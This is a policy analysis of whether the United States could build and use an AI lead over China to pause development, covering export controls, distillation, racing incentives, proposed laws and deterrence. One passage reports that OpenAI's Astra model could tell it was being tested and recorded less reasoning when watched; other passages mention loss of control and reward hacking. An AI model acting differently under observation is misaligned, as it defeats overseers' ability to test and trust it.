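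China's own chip production is even further behind. Anthropic cites an analysis that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But it expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte by then, up from nearly three times. The 2028 figures imply that Huawei would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia that year.

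Chinese companies make up some of the shortfall with American chips. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Other Chinese companies rent chips in foreign data centres. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an IFP estimate that such rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China uses this capacity unless providers have to identify their customers.

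Licensed sales could reduce the American advantage more than smuggling. In December 2025 Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that a hypothetical three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. An H200 performs about as many calculations per second as an H100, so three million of them would be equivalent to 37 sites the size of Horinger.

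### How a large compute gap becomes a small model gap

American companies have about sixteen times as much compute as Chinese ones but are only six or seven months ahead. The main reason is that each further step in ability takes several times as much compute as the last. IFP's estimate that this advantage should be worth 13 months implies about three and a quarter months for each doubling. If that rate holds for other ratios, and distillation always gives China about half the lead back, the leads are as follows:

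| American compute advantage | Lead with no distillation | Lead if distillation recovers half |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 months | 1.6 months |
| 11-fold | 11.2 months | 5.6 months |
| 16-fold | 13.0 months | 6.5 months |
| 50-fold | 18.3 months | 9.2 months |
| 100-fold | 21.6 months | 10.8 months |
| 170-fold | 24.1 months | 12.0 months |

Followers also save money by waiting. The practice tasks and specialised data used to train models often become much cheaper within months, according to ChinaTalk, and by then American companies have shown which methods work. American companies also have more customers, so some of their extra compute goes into answering questions. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week.

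The gap between American and Chinese models is probably small more because of distillation than because of efficient engineering. Chinese engineers are inventive, and DeepSeek in particular has found ways to do more with fewer chips. But American companies can adopt those ideas, and they have more compute for running experiments.

### Restricting chips and chipmaking equipment

Export controls mainly slow the follower's own research. That makes them especially useful to a country that plans to pause, because the follower can continue that research during the pause even after it has nothing left to copy.

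There is good evidence that the export controls have slowed Chinese companies. Executives at several of them say a chip shortage is their main constraint. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. In April 2026 testimony to Congress, Chan blamed both the controls and a shortage of capital. Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that the Chinese lag could reach nine months (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

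Kimi K3 seems to be evidence against the export controls, but how to interpret it depends on which chips its developer, Moonshot, used. Days before its release, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese companies were "simply too compute poor" to reach the frontier, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in November that Moonshot, DeepSeek and two other companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. If he is right, Kimi K3 is evidence that the controls leak, but it is little evidence of what a Chinese company could do without American chips.

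On 16 November the Commerce Department tried to close one gap in its export controls, Chinese companies' remote use of American AI chips abroad. Its new rule requires exporters to get a licence before supplying a data centre in any country that will give Chinese-owned companies more computing power than about 750 H100s (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to five countries where the risk of diversion is high. One of them is Singapore, the home of Megaspeed, which is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China (ETV Bharat, *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access*, 2026).

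The rule might not lengthen the lead much by itself. If it took away a quarter of China's compute, the American advantage would rise from sixteenfold to about 21-fold. At three and a quarter months per doubling, that would add less than six weeks to the lead. Loosening the controls could have a much larger effect. IFP once projected that chip sales to China would cut the advantage from tenfold to twofold, which would shorten the lead by about seven and a half months.

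Export controls can backfire by giving Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese chips, which helps Chinese chipmakers improve. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips as already running popular models and starting to train new ones. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a model with a trillion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 50,000 Chinese chips. Anthropic replies that the Chinese government was investing heavily in chipmaking years before the controls began, and that China still can't make advanced chips in large numbers.

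Export controls on chips raise demand for Chinese chips, but limits on equipment hold back supply, so both sides are partly right. China can't buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and its chip software is unreliable. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. Faster Chinese chipmaking is therefore a serious problem for a lead that has to last into the 2030s, but probably a small one for a pause before 2030.

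### Blocking distillation

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation is a normal technique that companies also use to make smaller versions of their own models, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). These six are accused of using competitors' outputs without permission. Early in 2026 Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*. By September Anthropic had attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone.

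Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much distilling American models helps them. In November Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and NDTV published the findings in *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. In one project, researchers in Shanghai used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to build training examples for an Alibaba model. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents show that distillation is common in China, but many concern small models, so they don't show how much it helps the best ones.

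Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, doubts that Chinese companies depend on distillation. Beren's company distils too, because models are cheaper and easier to work with than human experts. But distilled data mostly gives a model its starting point, and the largest gains come from later training on problems whose answers a computer can check. China also has plenty of experts who could write training data instead. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* adds that the value of copying any one skill fades as more models acquire it. If Beren is right, an end to distillation would slow China only while its companies built replacements.

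American companies have begun to defend against distillation by hiding their models' full reasoning and flagging suspicious users. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects them to find ways around the defences. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Coding ability is especially hard to protect because customers have to see the code a model writes and the actions it takes, even if its reasoning is hidden.

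Blocking distillation encourages Chinese chipmaking less than chip controls do, but it gives Chinese companies a reason to develop their own data industry, which Qian considers far behind the American one.

### Theft, publication and open models

Better security protects against a sudden loss of the lead through theft, although a thief would still need chips to run and improve a stolen model. It is also unlikely to speed up Chinese chipmaking, which makes it one of the safer ways to protect a lead. But its effectiveness is hard to measure, because a successful theft might go undetected.

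Publishing less would slow the spread of ideas, though probably not by much. Epoch AI compares AI breakthroughs to the four-minute mile. Once one laboratory shows that something is possible, others put more effort into reproducing it, and they learn from gossip and from researchers who change jobs. Delaying a model's release would hide both the method and the proof that it works. According to ChinaTalk, an extra six-month delay could deprive Chinese companies of about six months of fresh models to learn from. Secrecy would also make it harder for outside researchers to study the models' risks.

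American companies publish some model weights as well. OpenAI released an open model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, two days before GPT-5. The open model scored about ten points lower than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. Withholding the best model's weights limits what rivals gain, but they can still download and study an open model without a fraudulent account.

Most leading Chinese companies release their models more openly than American companies do. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, argues that this openness helps Chinese companies improve faster by building on each other's work. It also spreads AI capability far beyond China. If open models are four months behind the frontier, any company or government with enough hardware can be equally close, and can remove the models' safeguards. A pause agreed between Washington and Beijing would leave those models available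 for others to develop further.

Anthropic sees signs that Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models private, though Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3 openly. If Chinese companies stop publishing their best models, other countries will have less to build on, but the companies will also learn less from one another.

### Whether a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two scenarios. In the first, the United States stops smuggling, closes off foreign data centres, tightens limits on chipmaking equipment and curbs distillation. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, and China matches that year's breakthroughs only in 2029 or 2030. In the second, the United States leaves the loopholes open or loosens the controls, and China stays a few months behind while using AI more widely in its economy and army. Anthropic claims only that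 the larger lead "may be possible" and gives no calculation for the range.

IFP's figures make a 12-month American lead plausible if distillation stops completely. But if distillation continued to erase half the lead, the United States would need about 170 times as much compute as China to get 12 months ahead.

A lead of 24 months would require almost everything to go right. Anthropic cites an estimate that stronger controls would leave America with about 11 times as much compute as China, which translates to a lead of only 11 months on IFP's scale. If China had to rely entirely on Huawei and the compute ratio came to match the 2027 output figures, America would have about 50 times as much compute and a lead of 18 months. Reaching that ratio would take years, because Chinese companies would keep the chips they already have. These conversions are rough, and AI that does its own research could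 make extra compute more valuable.

Anthropic would also profit from the policies it recommends. Its closed models compete with Chinese models that Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* describes as close to the frontier at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic asks the government to punish companies that copy its models and to promote American AI abroad. This gives it a reason to emphasise the optimistic end of the range, though it doesn't make its forecast wrong.

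### Why a larger lead might not last

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, thinks the lead has already gone. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes his July report, "China has caught up in frontier AI". *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts America's three leading companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. To stay a year ahead of China, the United States would have to stay a year ahead of whichever Chinese company did best.

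Two common reasons for expecting China to catch up are weaker. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that power can't replace missing chips. China also trains many excellent researchers, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

The United States has kept a lead of about half a year over China through several generations of AI models. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025, and the gap never fell below four months. The lead never reached two years in that period, even though the United States has restricted chip exports to China since October 2022. This record doesn't support predicting either a permanent lead or an imminent tie.

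## Whether the leading country would in fact slow down

A lead of six to nine months would let the United States stop for a while before China caught up, but the government or the companies would still have to decide to stop. Current American leaders don't want to, and the companies feel pressure from one another as well as from China. Amodei wrote on 30 November that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A company that stopped for half a year would probably lose its place to an American rival before China passed it.

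### Why American companies race each other

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies going through the takeoff to AI that surpasses human scientists. Each company spends 5% of its compute on safety, chooses how much to spend on making models more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers. If any company causes a catastrophe, all three lose everything. Otherwise each keeps a business worth 1, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3, such as leadership of the market. Finishing early improves a company's chance of winning the prize, from a third when all three are level to 55% when it is a year ahead of two level rivals.

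Suppose one of three companies considers finishing a month later. Its chance of winning falls by about 1.7 percentage points, which costs it 2.5% of its expected payoff. Waiting a month longer for the money costs another 0.25%. The company does only a third of the industry's dangerous research, so slowing alone produces a third of the safety gain that all three would produce by slowing together. It therefore accepts the delay only if a month's delay by all three would improve everyone's odds of survival by about 8.3%, three times its combined loss of 2.75%. If a common rule delayed all three, no company's chance of winning would change, and each would accept the month's delay for a gain of just 0.25%.

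For *N* companies, the general threshold is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ is the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning (0.075), and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain (one half). The table gives the results.

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
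| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One of the three slows alone | 0.06%; rivals 35% | 69 months; rivals about 20 | 57% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

When one of the three companies almost stops, it achieves only 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring. Its two rivals slow a little because each now has about an even chance of winning, and so has more to lose from a catastrophe. But they are still racing each other, and the gain from finishing a month earlier falls only from 2.75% of a company's expected payoff to about 2.5%. If the first company slowed only slightly, its rivals would not respond at all.

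Being ahead doesn't change a company's incentives much either. By the same arithmetic, a company a year ahead of both rivals gains about 2.1% in prize money from each month it saves, compared with 2.5% for one level with them.

Gan inferred how fierce the competition is from an assumption, without measuring it. The model assumes that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, and Gan then calculates how much the prize must matter to explain that. The benefit of a common rule also depends on how dangerous the race is. The rule lowers the risk of catastrophe by 69 percentage points if a full-speed race carries a 75% risk, but by 21 points if it carries a 25% risk.

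This model leaves out China, and the omission matters a great deal for the last two rows of the table. A 69-month takeoff is not feasible for a country whose rival can catch up in eight to ten months. Even the 12-month delay, which achieves only about two-fifths of the full reduction, is slightly too long. A common rule for American developers would therefore remove much of the domestic pressure to race, but competition from China would still limit how long they could slow down.

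Gan also finds that if all companies published their capability research immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. But China could read that research too, so the secrecy that protects America's lead over China also keeps American companies racing each other.

### Leading by example

Amodei expects restraint to spread further than it does in Gan's model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy each other's responsible practices to attract staff and customers. He asks people who join Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

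There is some evidence for this. Anthropic promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI later made a similar commitment. Mowshowitz praises both but says neither company has delivered the full access it promised, partly because each has intellectual property to protect. Outside evaluators also do little to slow a company down.

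Other developers have been less ready to copy the more expensive steps. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, while Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knew the original training date and will decide when the delay ends.

OpenAI's experience with its model Astra is more worrying. According to 80,000 Hours, the company paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. Safety testers then found that about half the time the model could tell it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. They told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The company was willing to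 pause training for a few weeks, but not to hold back a finished model when the evidence about its safety was unclear. A country deciding whether to use its lead to slow down will often face unclear evidence too.

### What companies have agreed to

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. (Trump has ordered federal agencies to call AI of any kind "super intelligence".) The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended but did not sign. Microsoft is one of the largest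 owners of AI compute.

Each company promised to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and to have an internal team check that this monitoring works. It also promised to hire an outside auditor and to put an independent committee of its board in charge of fixing any problems. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. According to the text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but for now the accord carries no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

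The accord doesn't limit how fast companies may develop AI, so Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before. The accord's audits could still make the race safer by getting companies to do more safety work. In the model, if every company raised the share of its compute used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. It would fall further if the companies didn't respond to the lower risk by moving all their remaining compute into capability research.

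### Amodei's proposal for a law

Amodei's second essay is an outline for legislation, and it binds nobody unless Congress acts. It would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out its five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, as well as when they release it.
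- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a dangerous one.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
- A company could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match.

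The last two proposals, the waiting period and the limits on capability, would slow development. The waiting period is meant to stop AI from improving itself faster than people can study it. Anthropic already applies one to each new frontier model, but it lasts only 14 days, and Amodei calls his company's measures experiments, not permanent commitments. The limits on capability could slow progress much more, but he leaves the levels to an expert agency and suggests no figures.

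A waiting period could backfire if China kept racing. In Gan's earlier simulation of a leader with a racing rival, letting only older models assist AI research made a catastrophe more likely. Amodei's waiting period is a similar limit, though an agency could presumably adjust it if China sped up.

Mowshowitz supports most of the outline but asks what would make it effective. A company could probably meet the letter of a risk-report requirement without changing its behaviour. He thinks Anthropic itself has shown how, by writing one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeping another for its own decisions.

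### The argument over what to measure

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman proposed limits, which could change over time, on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, starting with an ability to monitor what the model is doing. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost", and that they could not tell whether other companies applied comparable standards.

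This proposal doesn't bind anyone either, including OpenAI. It contains no figure for the first limit, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

Altman and Brockman want to base the limits mainly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next word or piece of a word in text it hasn't seen. Lower scores are better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for the measure in OpenAI's November post *Perplexity and Intelligence*. On OpenAI's logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. That uncertainty is his main argument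 for using perplexity, because people can't design a test for a particular ability they haven't thought of.

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he doubted that perplexity could support a limit. Perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text. The second stage, *reinforcement learning*, rewards the model for completing tasks and can make it far more capable without changing its perplexity.

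Kaplan's best evidence comes from OpenAI's models, as IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reported. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same score, 0.904 and 0.902, but o3 is 22 points higher on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 scores 0.876 and is 12 points below o3 on that index. A limit of 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase high scores instead of doing what people want.

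Pachocki had acknowledged that perplexity misses such gains and is hard to compare between companies. Kaplan would combine several measures, including general benchmarks, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and data on how much AI speeds up AI research. A combination is harder to game but also harder to write into a rule, because the measures may give conflicting results. A simple cap on training compute has problems too. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, so a law with that threshold would not have covered them.

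### Antitrust law

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to raise prices or hold back output. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay better models, a court might see it as that kind of agreement. Customers would get more computing power for existing models but wait longer for new ones. Gan notes that even the regular meetings promised in the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns.

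Altman wrote in September that companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a law before acting, according to Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. In the same month, however, Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging", as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported. Both can be right, because a company can hire auditors or write a safety case on its own, but a shared ceiling on capability achieves little unless its competitors accept it too.

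The government could reduce the antitrust risk to companies that agree on safety limits. The Justice Department already judges some joint research and standard-setting by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition, and it could state publicly that it would treat agreements on safety limits the same way. Congress could exempt such agreements from antitrust law, preferably with a regulator present to make sure that nobody discussed prices. Or the government could set the limit itself, so that the companies would not need an agreement.

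Another advantage of setting the limit by law is that the government could enforce it. An exemption would only make an agreement between companies legal. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge fails without enforcement, because each company gains by speeding up again once the others have slowed.

### Why a promise to slow down later is hard to keep

A country that builds a lead in order to pause has to give up something that becomes more valuable as the lead grows. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. Its filing warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue, according to Tech Trenches. On 30 November, the compiler of a major set of stock indexes added the shares, which obliged funds that track those indexes to buy them. Many ordinary savers therefore now have a small financial interest in Anthropic not slowing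 down. (The shares rose about 7% that morning, as news of the training delay spread, but the index purchases make it impossible to say what investors thought of the delay.)

Politicians and military commanders will also acquire an interest in continued development. A senator who has promised jobs from new data centres will not want those centres to stand half empty. Once the armed forces depend on the latest models, as Defense Secretary Hegseth wants, commanders will object to falling behind. These people could resist a slowdown without being reckless, because they might favour one in principle but think this year is the wrong time for it.

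A country's promise to slow down would also be hard to enforce, because a company can reinterpret its own policy and Congress can repeal its own laws. *Tech Trenches* notes that Anthropic's June pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same, and doubts that this would ever happen. But a company that slowed down regardless of its rivals would risk losing its position in exchange for the modest benefit shown in Gan's model.

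The best available remedy is to pass a law early that automatically starts a slowdown when models reach a stated level of capability. Opponents would then have to get a repeal through both houses of Congress and past the president, whereas without such a law the supporters of a slowdown need the votes. This only works if the law specifies thresholds, which the autumn's proposals do not.

### Whether the government might act

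The reason for optimism is that a government can impose a slowdown on all its companies at once. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could do this today with essentially no further preparation, beginning with a temporary pause in improving frontier models. On this view, having more frontier AI development in one country makes a slowdown easier.

Public opinion could push the United States to slow down. Two-thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast, according to 80,000 Hours. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban superintelligence. But people who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast may not vote on the issue, and Trump could veto any bill that the new Congress passed.

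Trump has changed his position quickly, though. He called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax on 14 September and signed the accord 15 days later. Further accidents could change his mind again, or his successor's. But so far he has accepted only measures that slow the companies slightly, and a slowdown long enough to use up much of the lead would be a far bigger step.

### Moving abroad

A strict American law might drive companies or data centres to other countries. A company can change its legal address in weeks, but most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and a company that left would need years to replace the compute it used there. It would also need advanced chips, which the US government can refuse to license for export. The November rule on data centres abroad already makes some exports depend on who will use the chips, although it targets Chinese-owned companies.

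Relocation is a small danger to a pause of a few months but a larger one to a slowdown of several years, because over several years companies would put their new data centres wherever the rules were loosest. This would reduce the American share of the world's compute, and so the government's ability to slow AI development. A law that covered only research done in the United States would encourage companies to move. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive by applying the same limits to any company that sells AI in the United States or uses American chips, and by persuading allies to adopt them. An ally that refused might gain a frontier AI industry of its own.

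### Power without an outside check

AI development is easiest to stop when there is only one developer. If *N* is 1, the threshold in Gan's formula falls to 0.25%, the same as under a common rule, because a monopolist has no competitors and bears all the risk it creates. This is an argument for merging America's AI companies or putting them under one national project.

But a monopolist would have less outside pressure to behave well. Amodei's "Race to the Top" depends on staff and customers being able to go elsewhere. With only one project, a researcher who thought it careless could not leave for a safer competitor. Whoever ran the project would decide whether to slow down and would also gain the most power by continuing. The Free Press Journal reported that Altman warned in September that one person or company might use an extraordinarily powerful AI to impose its views on everyone else,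 and that he wanted to keep any single laboratory or country from having outsized power. If the United States had a lead large enough to slow down for years on its own, it would arguably have the kind of power he fears.

A country can slow its AI companies without merging them. In Gan's model, three companies under one binding rule move at the same pace as a monopolist. But someone has to write and enforce that rule. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the start-up Argil, objects that Amodei's plan would give officials a switch to turn off AI with no check on the officials themselves. Le Pogam also expects the largest companies to shape the rules to keep out competitors.

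As a partial answer, Amodei's outline would let states pass stricter laws than Congress and keep companies liable for harm caused by their negligence, even if they had followed the rules. Judges and state governments could then act if a federal agency was too lenient, but they would be much less able to stop a president who used the agency to favour one company or took control of the most capable AI for himself. Trump has said he is considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, according to the Hindustan Times. If such a committee could halt a company's research, it would matter a great deal who chose its members and whether the president could dismiss them.

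## How rivals respond to one country's lead

The catch-up times calculated so far assume that China's government does not react to an American lead. It might react by spending more, sabotaging a data centre or proposing a deal.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that with a healthy lead, the United States could "cash in" part of it for safety work and negotiate from strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) objects that this ignores how China would react. According to the paper, the United States would have to reach superintelligence without China starting a war to prevent it, and then either intimidate the Chinese government into accepting American terms or disarm China with tolerable losses.

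### The security dilemma

A country that arms itself only for protection can still frighten its neighbour, which sees the weapons but has to guess at the motive. If the neighbour arms in reply, both countries have spent a great deal and neither is safer. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. It can happen even if neither country plans to attack, as long as neither can be sure what the other intends.

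Rivals would find it hard to tell why the United States was building a lead in AI, because it would need the same chips, data centres and export controls for a safe pause as for domination. Some American statements suggest the aim is domination. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that Amodei has called for democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority", leading to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

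AI is also harder to count than missiles or aircraft. Rendall and his co-authors warn that two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about which is stronger. Both might then enter a crisis expecting to win.

A follower that feels threatened has several options, and they affect a planned pause in different ways.

| Follower's response | Time it needs | Effect on the leader's pause |
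|---|---|---|
| Race harder | Weeks to months | Shortens it |
| Build its own chip industry | Years | Little effect at first, a large one later |
| Steal the leader's models | Possibly days | Could end it at once |
| Sabotage or attack | Days to months | Uses up the lead and risks war |
| Slow down too | Months | Lengthens it |
| Bargain | Months to years | Could replace the lead with an agreement |

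Gan's catch-up formula gives a rough estimate of how much time a rival could gain by racing harder. If an American halt prompted China to move all its compute into research, instead of the usual half, its own research would run about 1.4 times as fast. With a six-month American lead, the catch-up time would fall from 8.3 months to 6.4 if half of China's progress had come from copying, and from 12.1 to 10.1 if 80% had. China would therefore catch up about two months sooner without any more chips, though its AI companies would have to stop serving customers.

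Stealing the leader's technology is the quickest response and the hardest to prove. *China urges US to abandon bias following AI IP claims* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the White House accused China in April of taking intellectual property from American AI laboratories on an industrial scale, and that China's Foreign Ministry replied that there was no evidence.

There is less evidence that a rival would follow the leader's restraint. Rendall and colleagues argue that no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share its safety methods. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But neither country had to give up any weapons to use these locks, whereas China would lose some of its progress by slowing down.

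### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. For the sake of argument, they accept that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. Such an advantage would require a leap in ability too fast for others to match and a way to defeat nuclear deterrents.

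If both premises are true, a country that races has to get past three dangers:

- A nuclear-armed rival might attack the project before it succeeds. It might judge that it could keep a limited strike on data centres or chip factories from growing into a full war.
- The country might lose control of its own AI. Very rapid progress leaves little time to develop ways of controlling it, and a system able to defeat any army could also overpower the country that built it.
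- Whoever controls the AI could seize power at home, as the authors of Plan A also fear.

Better security doesn't remove the danger of war, because China has more reason to attack if it can't keep up by stealing American research. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid an attack. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it wouldn't be racing. The United States might hide its progress, but that would be hard with such a large project. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be too close for either side to risk stopping for safety work. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to build a lead first, because a lead long enough for a pause is also long enough to convince China that it is losing.

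Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* can expect 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so it should hold back if *p* is above one-ninth, or about 11%. Because this threshold is so low, even quite poor inspections might give a country enough confidence to hold back.

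This result assumes that a country gains little by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the threshold would rise to 50%. If it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma and trust would not be enough. A government that is confident it can control superintelligence might well value racing alone that highly, so the disagreement is largely about how dangerous winning the race would be.

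Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it will go ahead. But if it could bring its estimate for China below 10%, for example through inspections, it would do better to wait.

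Rendall and colleagues doubt that China would attack today, because superintelligence doesn't exist yet and politicians may dismiss it as science fiction. A cyberattack also might not destroy a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a country risking nuclear war over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if one country could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself. They also fear that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, the source of most advanced chips, more likely to end in war.

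The danger of an attack would therefore be greatest shortly before the takeoff, when supporters of a surgical pause want to use the lead to pause. Pausing then might calm China, but only if China could tell that work had stopped.

The argument is weaker when the lead is modest. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from a country's ordinary wish to stay ahead in technology, and they don't claim that wish leads to war. A country could keep a six-month lead for years without provoking an attack. But Amodei and others expect ordinary progress to turn into rapid self-improvement, perhaps soon, and China might not know when that happens.

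### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, reaches a similar conclusion about dominance but relies on threats to prevent it. They expect that no great power would let a rival turn an AI lead into permanent control of the world. Each would spy on the other's projects and sabotage any that came too close, first covertly and then, if necessary, with open cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centres. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They hope the threat would stop either country from letting AI systems do AI research with no people involved.

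On this account, a country can't use a lead to dominate its rivals, because they would wreck its AI project first. It could still use the lead to pause, since its rivals would have much less reason to attack if it stopped short of fully automating research.

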